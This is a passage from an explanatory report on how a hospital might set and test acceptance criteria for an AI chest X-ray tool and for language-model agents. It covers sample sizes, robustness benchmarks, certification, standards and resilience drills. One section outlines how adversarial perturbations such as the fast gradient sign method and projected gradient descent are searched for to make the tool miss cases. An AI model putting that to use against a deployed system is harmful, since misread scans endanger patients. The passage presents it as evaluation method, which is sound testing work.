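A tool with a true value of 0.86 meets the threshold but would pass a test with 136 cases only about 8% of the time. The test therefore requires strong evidence before approval, which is reasonable when a wrong approval harms patients and a wrong rejection leaves them with the care they already have. Where existing care is poor, a hospital could justify a false-approval rate of 10%, which needs only about 97 cases. Many statistical packages report two-sided 95% intervals, which leave 2.5% at each end. Requiring the lower end of such an interval to exceed 0.85 raises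 the number of cases to 176, so the criterion should specify whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided.

Non-inferiority tests need more cases because the comparator's performance is uncertain too. If the tool and the comparator both find 92% of cases and read different images, showing that the tool is at most 7 percentage points worse takes about 186 cases for each. The test usually needs fewer cases if both read the same images.

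Specificity seldom determines the size of the test, since 6,800 images include more than 6,600 without a collapsed lung. Searching the hospital's archive for reports that mention a collapsed lung would find 136 cases quickly, but it would leave out those that the original radiologist missed. These are probably among the hardest, so the tool would look better than it is. Counting repeated images of one patient as separate cases would make the results look more precise than they are. If each patient contributed two images and the tool's results on them had a correlation of 0.5, the hospital would need 204 images to match the precision of 136 images from separate patients.

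### Passing in all six conditions

A tool with a true sensitivity of 0.92 in all six conditions has an 80% chance of passing the test in any one of them. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all six is 0.8⁶, or 26%. Raising that chance to 80% requires a power of about 96% in each test, which means about 236 true cases per condition.

Six conditions then require 1,416 cases, but this hospital sees only 1,000 a year and had planned to use images from the past 12 months. Overlap between conditions reduces the total a little, because an 83-year-old imaged on a portable machine counts towards two of them. It also makes a tool that passes one test more likely to pass the other, so the 26% is a low estimate. To make up the shortfall, the hospital can go further back in its archive, borrow images from hospitals with the same machines or drop a condition. It can also include more cases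 of poor positioning, the condition that blocks the whole release. With about 220 such cases instead of 136, the risk of blocking a good tool for that reason falls from 20% to 5%.

The false-approval rate does not rise with the number of conditions. Suppose the tool is inadequate on images from the older detector. It has at most a 5% chance of passing the test on those images, and requiring it to pass the other five tests as well can only lower its chance of full approval, whether or not the tests are independent. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection–union test. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort*, a paper on diagnostic studies, applies it to sensitivity and specificity, so a diagnostic test succeeds only if it beats the minimum on both.

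The guarantee covers full approval only. The hospital also allows a tool that fails on portable machines to run on other images, and each such partial approval carries its own 5% risk. If a tool were at the 0.85 threshold in all six conditions, its chance of passing in at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁶, again about 26%. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. A vendor that makes cosmetic changes and submits an inadequate tool three times, each time on new images, has up to a 14% chance of getting it approved. The criterion should therefore limit the number of attempts or require more certainty on each retest.

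Stopping early for failure is safe because it gives a bad tool no extra chance to pass. *Rapid community point-of-care testing for COVID-19 (RAPTOR-C19)*, a study protocol, includes such a rule. Its example assumes 200 participants and minimums of 80% for sensitivity and 95% for specificity. The researchers can then drop a test as soon as it has more than seven false negatives or two false positives. With 136 cases, the hospital can stop once the tool has missed 14.

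### Accuracy on a test set and accuracy beyond it

All these calculations treat the test images as a sample from the hospital's future patients. Many published evaluations of language models leave it unclear whether they treat their questions as a sample too. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is expected performance on all the questions from which that set was sampled.

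Lenskjold and colleagues point out that software like the X-ray tool gives the same answer to the same image every time. If it flags 123 of 136 cases, its sensitivity on that test set is 90.4%, with no statistical uncertainty, but its sensitivity on similar patients could plausibly be as low as 85%. A vendor who reports the 90.4% without an interval describes the test set accurately but leaves out how much the sensitivity could differ for such patients, which is what the hospital needs to know.

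Language models add another source of variation because they can answer the same question differently each time. For example, two hypothetical models might each score 80% on 200 questions. The consistent model always gets the same 160 right, while the erratic model has an 80% chance on every question. After a single run, the 95% interval for generalized accuracy is about ±5.5 points for both. Asking every question five times narrows it to ±2.5 points for the erratic model but leaves it at ±5.5 for the consistent one, which would need new questions to narrow it. NIST's summary of the report gives a real example, in which a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. The models answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their performance varied more between table questions.

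Keller and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data and 22 language models, using three well-known benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy. NIST notes that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who chose the higher-scoring model might see no improvement on the questions the buyer needs answered.

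The report favours a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. This method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging, but requires more assumptions, some of which an evaluator can check against the data. The analysis also showed that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the AI models found the questions. This matters for the hospital because it chose several of its six conditions by asking what makes an X-ray hard for a person to read.

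An interval of this kind does not account for changes in the population. If a new detector comes into use next year, future images will no longer resemble the sample, and a larger sample from last year would not correct for the difference.

NIST's other 2026 guidance, NIST AI 800-2, covers how to run such evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as a draft of voluntary practices for language models and agents, with sections on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and reporting. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators state their objective first, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims beyond the benchmark's scope. It does not set a threshold or sample size. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation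 and Science built on the draft in July and advised evaluators to use power analysis to check whether a benchmark has enough items. NIST took comments until 31 March, and the text still appears to be a draft, because the network's guidance links to that version and the updates from NIST's centre included no final one in early December.

### Failures too rare to count

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that averages hide how bad the failures are. The Princeton researchers argue that a system with rare catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than one that fails more often but harmlessly. They ask evaluators to repeat each task several times and to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity. Reporting these would help a buyer only if the report also gave the number of trials, since the worst result in 5,000 attempts will usually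 look worse than the worst in 50.

Suppose a software fault could drop an image from the hospital's reading list, so that no radiologist ever reads it. The hospital runs 300 images through the tool and none disappears. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With 300 trials, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but at 50,000 images a year, a 1% rate would still mean 500 lost X-rays.

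To show that the tool loses fewer than one image a year on average, the hospital would need about 150,000 images without a loss, or three years' work. A single loss during the test would raise the number needed to about 237,000. The trials must also be independent. If the fault occurs only after the server has run for a week, 300 images in one afternoon count as little more than one trial.

Severe failures therefore need their own thresholds, and sampling alone will rarely show that a system meets them. Princeton University cites aviation, where aircraft systems must meet different reliability targets for different categories of consequence. The hospital can treat one lost image as a failed test, look for conditions that might cause a loss, and add a safeguard that it can test separately. For example, another program could compare the number of images received with the number on the reading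 list and sound an alarm if they differ.

The hospital can test the alarm by deleting images on purpose, as many times as it needs. If the alarm catches all 300 deletions, it misses less than about 1% of losses. If the tool also loses less than 1% of images, fewer than 1 in 10,000 images, or five a year, are lost without an alarm. The hospital can be at least 90% confident that both 1% bounds hold. Multiplying the two rates assumes that the tool and the alarm fail for unrelated reasons. If both run on the same server, one crash could disable them together, and the bound on images lost without an alarm would return to 1%.

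## Testing robustness before release

Once the hospital has set a threshold and a sample size, it needs inputs that test the tool under each condition. It can collect real images from other machines and patients, or damage existing images in controlled steps. It can also have someone search for the smallest change that makes the tool fail, or ask the vendor to prove that no change within a small range will. Real images are the most realistic test. A proof covers every change within its range, but that range is usually tiny. According to NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation*, each trustworthiness characteristic needs its own set of measurements, and the context of use can change how to measure even a single component.

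### Real data from new sites and groups

The simplest way to learn how the X-ray tool performs on another hospital's images is to run it on them. The tester doesn't need a theory about how the two hospitals differ. However, the result applies only to that hospital, and it doesn't show what caused a poor score, because the equipment, staff and patients all changed at once.

Current medical models lose accuracy when the data change. *nnFoundation* (2026) gives results for radiology models on seven pairs of familiar and shifted data. The scores measure how well the regions a model marks overlap with a reference, where 1 is a perfect match. One version averaged 0.849 on familiar data and 0.749 on shifted data, retaining 88.2% of its score. Another version, built on a different type of network, retained 88.5% but scored lower on both (0.822 and 0.727). The difference in share retained is too small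 to be meaningful, but a buyer who ranked the two versions by it would pick the weaker model.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tried to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. They tested 204 models built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they plotted 78 ordinary models, accuracy on the original photographs predicted accuracy on a newly collected set almost perfectly. They defined "effective robustness" as whatever this trend fails to predict:

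ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the original data, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted data, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with that acc₁. Suppose that chest X-ray tools that detect collapsed lungs with a sensitivity of 0.93 on their original images usually reach 0.86 at an outside hospital, and that tools with 0.97 usually reach 0.91 (invented figures). A tool that goes from 0.93 to 0.89 has an effective robustness of +0.03, while one that goes from 0.97 to 0.89 has −0.02. Both find the same share of collapsed lungs at the outside hospital, so its patients have no reason to prefer either. The measure is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a training method helped. Fitting the trend also requires results from dozens of comparable models, which a hospital choosing between two products won't have.

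Most techniques meant to make models robust gave no effective robustness on the natural shifts that Taori and colleagues tested. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, and even that failed for some models trained on 100 times the usual amount. Those models are now old, but the recent radiology results are consistent with this. In *nnFoundation*, the network first trained on other scans scored 0.749 on shifted data, while the same network trained from scratch scored 0.704. The intervals around both figures are wide because there were only seven settings.

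A tester who wants to know the cause of a drop needs pairs of inputs that differ in a single respect. ISO/IEC's (2025) draft standard on statistical tests of robustness distinguishes such pairs from two separate sets of data, one normal and one abnormal. The outside hospital's images are a separate set. To create pairs, the X-ray hospital could match images of the same patient from just before and just after staff insert a chest tube. If the tool flags only the second image, it has probably learned to recognise tubes. Such pairs are scarce, and they are rarely perfect because the lung starts to re-expand once the tube is in. But a few dozen could reveal a fault that would go unnoticed in hundreds of unpaired images.

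### Graded corruption

Damaging images digitally gives the tester as many pairs as the archive has images, each differing only in the damage. Testers add blur, noise or loss of contrast at several levels of severity and watch how errors grow. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced the usual measure in 2019, together with a set of photographs damaged in 15 ways at five levels. Their corruption error divides a model's errors, summed over the five levels, by those of a fixed baseline model:

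CE = Σ E(s) / Σ E₀(s)

E(s) is the model's error rate at severity s and E₀(s) is the baseline's. Dividing by the baseline stops the hardest kinds of damage from dominating the average across kinds. The following invented figures are percentages of collapsed lungs missed on blurred images:

| Blur level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | 10 | 12 | 14 | 22 | 32 | 90 |
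| Baseline tool | 15 | 20 | 25 | 40 | 50 | 150 |

The corruption error is 90/150, or 0.60, so the new tool makes 40% fewer errors than the baseline. A weaker baseline would have made this reduction larger, and the tool still misses almost a third of cases at the highest level. The rows are more useful than the ratio for a pass or fail decision. The tool's measured sensitivity stays above 0.85 up to level 3. The hospital can photograph a test pattern with its older detector, find which blur level matches the result, and require the tool to pass at that level. The hospital should leave out any level at which radiologists can no longer see the collapsed lung.

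Modern general-purpose image models still lose accuracy when images are damaged by effects such as blur or frost. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that glass blur reduced the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used model, by 9.4% on ImageNet, and that simulated frost reduced the accuracy of another model, DINOv2, by 3.3% on photographs of food. It also reports that the loss can be predicted from how far the damaged copies of an image spread apart in the model's internal representation. A vendor could measure that spread without expert labels and use it to decide which kinds of damage to test fully.

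Researchers disagree about whether results on synthetic damage carry over to real changes. Taori and colleagues (2020) found that robustness to synthetic damage was at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural shifts. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) traced part of the problem to the choice of damage, since some selections predicted natural robustness much better than others. Contrary to Taori and colleagues, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found a very strong correlation between scores on digitally damaged images and scores on photographs taken in real adverse conditions, for models trained to label the parts of street scenes. It concluded that collecting such photographs is unnecessary.

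These findings conflict less than they seem to, because digital fog resembles real fog, while many of the natural shifts in the 2020 study changed which objects and scenes the photographs showed. Blurring images cannot imitate that. A correlation across models also helps only to rank them, so it can suggest which of ten models will do best in fog, but not whether the best one will exceed 0.85. Part of the correlation may also reflect that better models do better on everything, an effect that effective robustness was meant to remove.

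For the X-ray tool, the hospital can reasonably use blur and reduced contrast to explore how the tool will perform on images from the older detector, then confirm the result on real images. It cannot digitally simulate a patient lying down, because the air around the lung then collects in a different place.

### Worst-case inputs and the cost to accuracy

While a corruption test applies the same kind of damage to every image, an adversarial test searches for the small change that does the most harm to each one. The tester first sets a limit, ε, on how far any pixel may change. In the 2020 study the larger limit was 2/255 of the brightness range, which is hard to see. The fast gradient sign method then calculates whether lightening or darkening each pixel increases the model's error, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and trims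 the total change back to the limit after each one. The result is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong under the largest change allowed, which is also the measure in the ISO/IEC draft.

If the search makes the tool miss 30 of 100 cases, the hospital knows that the worst case is at least that bad. If it finds nothing, a stronger search might still find failures, so the criterion has to name the method, the limit and the number of steps, as well as the failure rate it allows. Both methods need access to the model's internal calculations, so the vendor usually has to run them or give an outside tester access. Such precisely chosen changes rarely occur by chance, so the test matters most if someone could tamper with the image files, a risk that belongs with the security tests for other kinds of attack.

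Training a model on adversarial images makes it harder to fool but often lowers its accuracy. Taori and colleagues measured this on neighbouring video frames, which look almost identical to people but can produce different answers from a model. On one set of videos, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points, meaning they did that much better than the trend predicted for models of their accuracy. But they beat the trend only because their accuracy had fallen so far. When the researchers compared such models with ordinarily trained versions of the same network, the adversarially trained models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the most difficult frames. Taori and colleagues therefore also report "relative robustness", the change in accuracy on the shifted data after a technique is applied. A useful technique should improve both effective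 and relative robustness.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that fine-tuning a general model for a specific task can weaken the detection of unfamiliar inputs. If the vendor retrains the X-ray tool on the hospital's own images, the hospital should repeat the test with children's X-rays and damaged files even if the tool's sensitivity has risen, because the new version may have become worse at rejecting them.

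Accuracy on familiar scans and accuracy on shifted ones sometimes conflict, but not always. In the 2026 radiology results, more varied training data improved both. If the criterion sets a minimum for ordinary images and for each difficult condition, the hospital doesn't have to predict whether improving one will reduce the other.

### Mathematical guarantees

Formal methods try to prove that a system has no failures within a defined range of inputs, instead of searching for failures. ISO/IEC (2023), a standard on applying these methods to neural networks, gives the example of a photograph that a network correctly labels as a car. The tester requires the label to stay the same for every rotation of up to 5 degrees. A program then proves that the requirement holds, finds a counterexample or returns an inconclusive result. A proof covers every rotation in the range, which no number of test images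 could do, but it applies only to that photograph.

Formal methods can provide guarantees for all possible inputs too, but someone must define what a valid input is. That is feasible for aircraft collision avoidance, where inputs such as speed and distance have clear meanings and limits, but nobody can specify which grids of pixels count as chest X-rays. These methods can also become impractical as networks grow.

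Randomised smoothing scales better, at the price of a guarantee that holds with high probability instead of certainty. The vendor makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the answer that most copies receive. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 how to calculate a certified radius, R, within which no change to the image can alter that majority answer. With two possible answers, "flag" and "no flag", it is:

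R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower confidence bound on the share of noisy copies that receive the majority answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Distance means the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the vendor has established that at least 99% of noisy copies get a flag. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, R is 0.25 × 2.326, or about 0.58.

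That distance is small. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel image, it allows each pixel to change by 0.0026, about two-thirds of one step on a scale of 256 greys. Turning a ten-by-ten-pixel black square white is a change of 10, far outside the radius. The guarantee also applies to the majority vote, not the original tool, so the hospital would have to process thousands of noisy copies for every patient. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it can also hide the faint line at the edge of a collapsed lung.

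A hospital worried about tampering could still base a criterion on certificates, for example that the tool must flag more than 80% of true cases with a certified radius of at least 0.5 (invented figures). Certificates don't help with the six conditions on the hospital's list, because a new machine or a different posture changes the image by far more than 0.58.

### What ISO/IEC 24029 standardises

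The ISO/IEC 24029 series is the closest thing to an international standard for these tests. ISO/IEC (2021) published Part 1 as a technical report, which gives background and sets no requirements. Part 2 is a 2023 standard on formal methods, and Part 3 is a draft on statistical methods. Voting on Part 3 had closed by 28 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC stage records, which still list it as under development.

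| Part | What it provides | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Overview (2021) | A workflow in six steps, from stating goals to deciding whether the system met them; a comparison of statistical, formal and empirical methods | The goals, metrics and tests |
| 2: Formal methods (2023) | Ways to state and prove properties, such as whether an output stays the same across a range of inputs | The range of inputs and the property to prove |
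| 3: Statistical methods (draft, 2025) | Rules for describing conditions, choosing data, setting thresholds and retesting during use | The conditions, the threshold values and how often to retest |

Parts 1 and 3 define robustness as the ability to maintain performance under "any circumstances", which is broader than NIST's "a variety of circumstances". Neither definition can be tested in full. Part 1 acknowledges that testers are unlikely to cover enough inputs to guarantee a system's performance, and describes each method as giving a partial indicator.

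The draft of Part 3 is the most useful to the hospital because it contains obligations. An organisation must set its threshold before the assessment and justify it in writing. It must test each kind of disturbance separately where possible, then test meaningful combinations, such as patients over 80 on portable machines. If it splits the data into regions, it must justify the split, which makes it harder to hide a weak group inside a strong one. ISO/IEC also advises testing again when a vendor moves a model to different hardware, since lower numerical precision can change its answers. Tradewind AI's defence checklist similarly has teams test every component alone and then test how the components interact, but it gives no metric or threshold.

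One of the draft's methods compares a system's performance in expected and unexpected conditions, and counts the system as robust if the drop is below a threshold. This is the "limited drop" reading of robustness, under which the best of the three invented tools failed because its baseline was high. A hospital that adopts the method should add a minimum sensitivity for each condition. The draft also says that an organisation that sets no threshold at the start of a project may set one during development, after looking at baseline performance, so a vendor could choose a limit that it already expects to meet. The buyer can prevent this by writing the threshold into the contract.

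### Language models and agents

Unlike the X-ray tool, a language model can give different answers to the same input, and an agent (a model that takes actions through other software) can take different steps each time. Suppose the hospital adds an agent that reads the tool's flags and reorders the reading list through the scheduling software. If it succeeds in 95% of trials and the trials are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. To have a 95% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need to succeed in 99.4% of trials.

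On the pessimistic assumption that attempts are independent, an agent with a 95% success rate on every task has about a 66% chance of completing the same task eight times in a row. An agent that always completes 95 of 100 tasks and always fails the other five has the same overall success rate, but its chance of eight successes on a task picked at random is 95%. Real agents fall somewhere between these two figures, and testers can find out where only by running each task repeatedly.

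Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, ran such trials on 18 current models. Their benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change names, order or layout while keeping the same logic. Every model answered every question six times. If c of the n answers are correct, the estimated chance that k attempts all succeed is:

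pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

A model that answers a question correctly in five of six attempts has a single-attempt score of 83%, but its score for four successes in a row is only C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Capability tests usually count a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, and by that rule the same model scores 100%.

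| Model | One attempt | Four out of four, same question | All 16 attempts across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single attempt but 29 points behind on the strictest measure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's repeated attempts at a question were independent, it would get four out of four on about 91% of questions. It does so on 97.5%, because it answers nearly all questions either always correctly or always wrongly. Results across variants of a question are closer to independent. Treating the four questions in a family as independent predicts a score of 77.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, close to the 80.5% it achieved. A tester who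 can run only 16 trials will therefore usually learn more from several versions of a task than from 16 repeats of one.

Different companies' models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. If a hospital used a second vendor's model to check the first, both could be wrong at once. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time did little to reduce these errors. On Gemini 4 Carbon, it raised the strictest score by 42 points for mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 points for vision tasks.

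These percentages don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one earlier model fail, and they tested single answers without tools. One person working alone also missed some of the original questions, getting 90.8% right, and nobody tested whether people could succeed 16 times in a row. The benchmark is better evidence that a model with a high average score can be inconsistent than of how often a model will fail at a given job.

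For agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and on simulated airline customer service. They ran every task five times, then made three kinds of changes:

- Rewording: five paraphrases of each instruction with the same meaning.
- Format: different field names, date formats and response layouts in the tools that the agent uses.
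- Tool faults: timeouts, login failures and faulty tool calls, each injected with a fixed probability of 20%.

For each kind of change, Rabanser and colleagues divided accuracy after the change by accuracy before it and capped the result at 1. Most models scored close to the maximum for format changes and for tool faults such as failed connections, but they differed widely on rewording. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their format changes were only a small sample of what agents meet in practice. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5.5, so the findings may not hold for the GPT-6 generation.

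Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to keep reliability separate from ability, so a hospital that uses them as criteria would also have to set a minimum success rate. An agent whose accuracy is 40% before and after rewording gets a perfect robustness score, while one that falls from 95% to 85% gets 0.89. Consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds in three of five runs therefore scores 0.04, while one that fails every run scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into production, with stricter requirements where no person reviews its actions. The test tasks also need checking. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because the other 24 had errors in the answer key or the instructions.

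Automated grading can introduce errors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and to make prompts and tasks resemble real use. Kelly and colleagues used one language model to grade answers and another to audit the failures, and the audit suggested that about 3% of the answers marked wrong were arguably right. So few errors hardly affect an average, but they can noticeably lower a score that fails a whole family of 16 attempts if one is marked wrong.

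A criterion for the hospital's agent could combine these points, as in this example with invented figures. Staff write 150 realistic reordering tasks in four wordings each, and the agent attempts each wording twice, with tool faults switched on in half of the attempts. The agent passes if, with 95% confidence, it completes all eight attempts on more than 90% of tasks and never removes an image from the list. The hospital calculates its confidence using the 150 tasks as the sample, not the 1,200 attempts.

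### A tool that passes on average

The hospital now runs its main test of the X-ray tool. It has assembled 236 true cases for each condition, some from older archives and other hospitals. For simplicity, no patient appears in more than one row. The tool passes only if the lower 95% bound is above 0.85. All figures are invented.

| Condition | Cases flagged | Sensitivity | Lower 95% bound | Result |
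|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside hospital | 222 of 236 | 0.94 | 0.91 | pass |
| Portable machines | 191 of 236 | 0.81 | 0.76 | **fail** |
| Older detector | 218 of 236 | 0.92 | 0.89 | pass |
| Patients over 80 | 216 of 236 | 0.92 | 0.88 | pass |
| Chest tubes | 226 of 236 | 0.96 | 0.93 | pass |
| Poor positioning | 214 of 236 | 0.91 | 0.87 | pass |
| **Average of all six** | 1,287 of 1,416 | 0.91 | 0.90 | pass |

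The vendor could truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 91% across six difficult conditions even though the tool misses nearly one in five collapsed lungs on portable-machine images. These images come from patients too ill to move, and the 45 collapsed lungs missed on them are more than a third of all the tool's misses. Under the rule it set beforehand, the hospital turns off the flags for portable images and can use the tool for the rest, provided the tool also stays within the limit on false flags. The table's best score, 0.96, may also be misleading, so the hospital checks the paired images from before and after tube insertion before relying on it.

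If the tool passed the earlier corruption tests with blur and noise set to match the portable machines, image quality is an unlikely cause of the failure, and the patients' posture is a more likely one. Training the tool on noisier images would then probably not fix the problem. The vendor would need more X-rays of patients lying down, and the hospital would need a new set of its own for the retest.

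## Testing resilience to failures and attacks

A tool can pass every robustness test and still lack resilience. Suppose the X-ray tool flags more than 90% of collapsed lungs in all six conditions but runs on a single server with no spare. When the server fails, the hospital needs two days to restore the flags. Another tool might be resilient but not robust. Suppose it misses half of the collapsed lungs on images from a new detector, but an alarm goes off within an hour, the reading list returns to order of arrival, and the technicians put the old detector back into service by evening.

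Other fields distinguish robustness from resilience differently. *Distribution Systems Hardening against Natural Disasters* (2017), a paper on power networks, treats robustness as one of four aspects of resilience, along with preparedness, resourcefulness and recovery. A hospital that borrows a test from power engineers should check what they meant by each term.

### The performance curve

Resilience engineering is the study of how systems such as power grids and railways cope with disruption. Its usual tool is a graph of performance over time, from before an event until after recovery. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces these graphs to 2003 work on earthquakes by Michel Bruneau and colleagues. In the simplest version, performance drops at once and climbs back in a straight line, forming a triangle whose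 area measures the lost performance. Many engineers call the graph a resilience curve, but *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends "performance curve" because the graph shows performance.

Dividing the area under the curve by the area for an undisturbed system gives a score between 0 and 1:

R = ∫ Q(t) dt / ∫ Q₀(t) dt

Q(t) is performance at time t, Q₀(t) is what performance would have been without the disruption, and both integrals cover the same period. *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022) uses service quality for Q(t) instead of equipment condition. The hospital should do the same, since a server can run normally while no flags reach the radiologists. The hospital can run a drill with old images, for which it knows the correct answers, and plot the share that the tool handles correctly and on time, relative to a normal day.

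Suppose a fault cuts this share to 60%, a fallback server restores it to 80% after half an hour, and full service returns four hours after the fault.

| Period | Function | Loss in hours of full service |
|---|---|---|
| First half hour | 60% | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Next 3.5 hours | 80% | 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7 |
| Remaining 20 hours | 100% | 0 |

The total loss is 0.9 hours, so the day's score is (24 − 0.9)/24, or 0.9625. A complete outage of 54 minutes gives the same score, and so does a tool that works at 96.25% of its normal level all day.

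These three days are very different for patients. A total outage may be safer than the partial failure, even though the tool loses more function, because radiologists can see that the flags have stopped and read the images in order of arrival. In the partial failure, two in five images at first have no reliable flag, and a radiologist can't tell whether an unflagged image is normal or the tool never processed it.

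A vendor can also improve the score by choosing a longer period. The same fault scores 0.775 over four hours and 0.995 over a week. The formula above also treats all hours alike, but Q₀(t) can instead be set to the number of images due each hour. If the hospital takes 12 chest X-rays an hour for nine hours of the day and two an hour for the rest, a 54-minute outage then scores 0.92 over a day if it happens in the daytime and 0.99 if it happens at night.

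A single score is useful for comparing two designs under the same fault, but a criterion needs separate limits on depth, duration and safety. Engineers already measure the first two separately. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), on metro disruptions, sorts the common measures into magnitude, duration, area and rate of change. *Network resilience* (2020) describes a measure that combines two limits without letting one offset the other: the probability that the loss stays below a maximum and that full recovery takes less than a maximum time. Neither limit covers safety, so the hospital adds a third:

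- Depth: function never falls below 50%.
- Duration: full service returns within four hours.
- Safety: within 15 minutes of the fault, the reading list either shows correct flags or displays a notice that the flags are off.

If the hospital wants 95% confidence that the tool meets all three limits in at least 90% of faults, it has to inject 29 faults and the tool has to meet the limits every time, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. The faults should be a representative mix, because restarting one server 29 times reveals little about how the tool handles a network failure. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) similarly argues that one performance curve shows how an infrastructure system handled one event, while curves from different events give a better picture of its general capacity to cope.

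### Four drills

*Response to the NIST RFI on an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a comment by Kratkiewicz, Staheli and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, recommends writing response and recovery plans before deployment. The responses it lists include taking the system offline, starting a backup, returning to alternative procedures and continuing with restrictions. The hospital can rehearse such plans to find out whether they work.

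| Drill | What the hospital does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Stops the server, slows the network, or substitutes a copy of the tool that never raises a flag | The fault and its start time; the performance curve; who or what noticed, and when; any lost images |
| Loss of an input or supplier | Blocks the link to the outside hospital or the vendor, or deletes part of the information in the image files | How the tool handled incomplete inputs; how long it worked without the supplier; time to clear the backlog |
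| Switch to manual work | Turns the flags off during a shift | Who decided to switch; when every radiologist knew; the longest wait for a reading; extra staff time |
| Rollback | Replaces the current version with the previous one | Time from the decision until the old version was running; whether its outputs match its earlier ones; which current criteria it meets |

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how the system responds. Engineers who run large networks of servers call this chaos engineering, and Kratkiewicz and colleagues suggested studying whether it could reduce risk in AI systems. The hospital should first run these drills on a copy of the system, using old images. Once they go well, it can repeat the less dangerous ones in live use, at a quiet hour, with a radiologist reading every image as it arrives.

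A silent fault takes the longest to notice. In the hospital's invented figures, the tool raises 14 or 15 flags a day, most of them false. If a fault stops all flags, an alarm that counts them must wait about eight hours before the chance of seeing no flags from a working tool falls below 1%. The hospital can detect the fault sooner by having the software send a known image of a collapsed lung through the tool every 15 minutes, without adding it to the reading list. This check catches a complete failure quickly but not a gradual decline in accuracy, which requires the drift monitoring done after release.

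Cutting off inputs can expose a weakness in an earlier safety decision. After the tool failed on images from portable machines, the hospital turned off its flags for them, using the field in each file that identifies the machine. If that field is blank, the tool may treat a portable-machine image as an ordinary one. The drill should show that the tool raises no flag when the field is blank and tells the radiologist why. The hospital can simulate the loss of the vendor's service by blocking the connection at its own firewall. This doesn't test how quickly the vendor can repair its own systems, so the hospital should also ask for the results of the vendor's drills.

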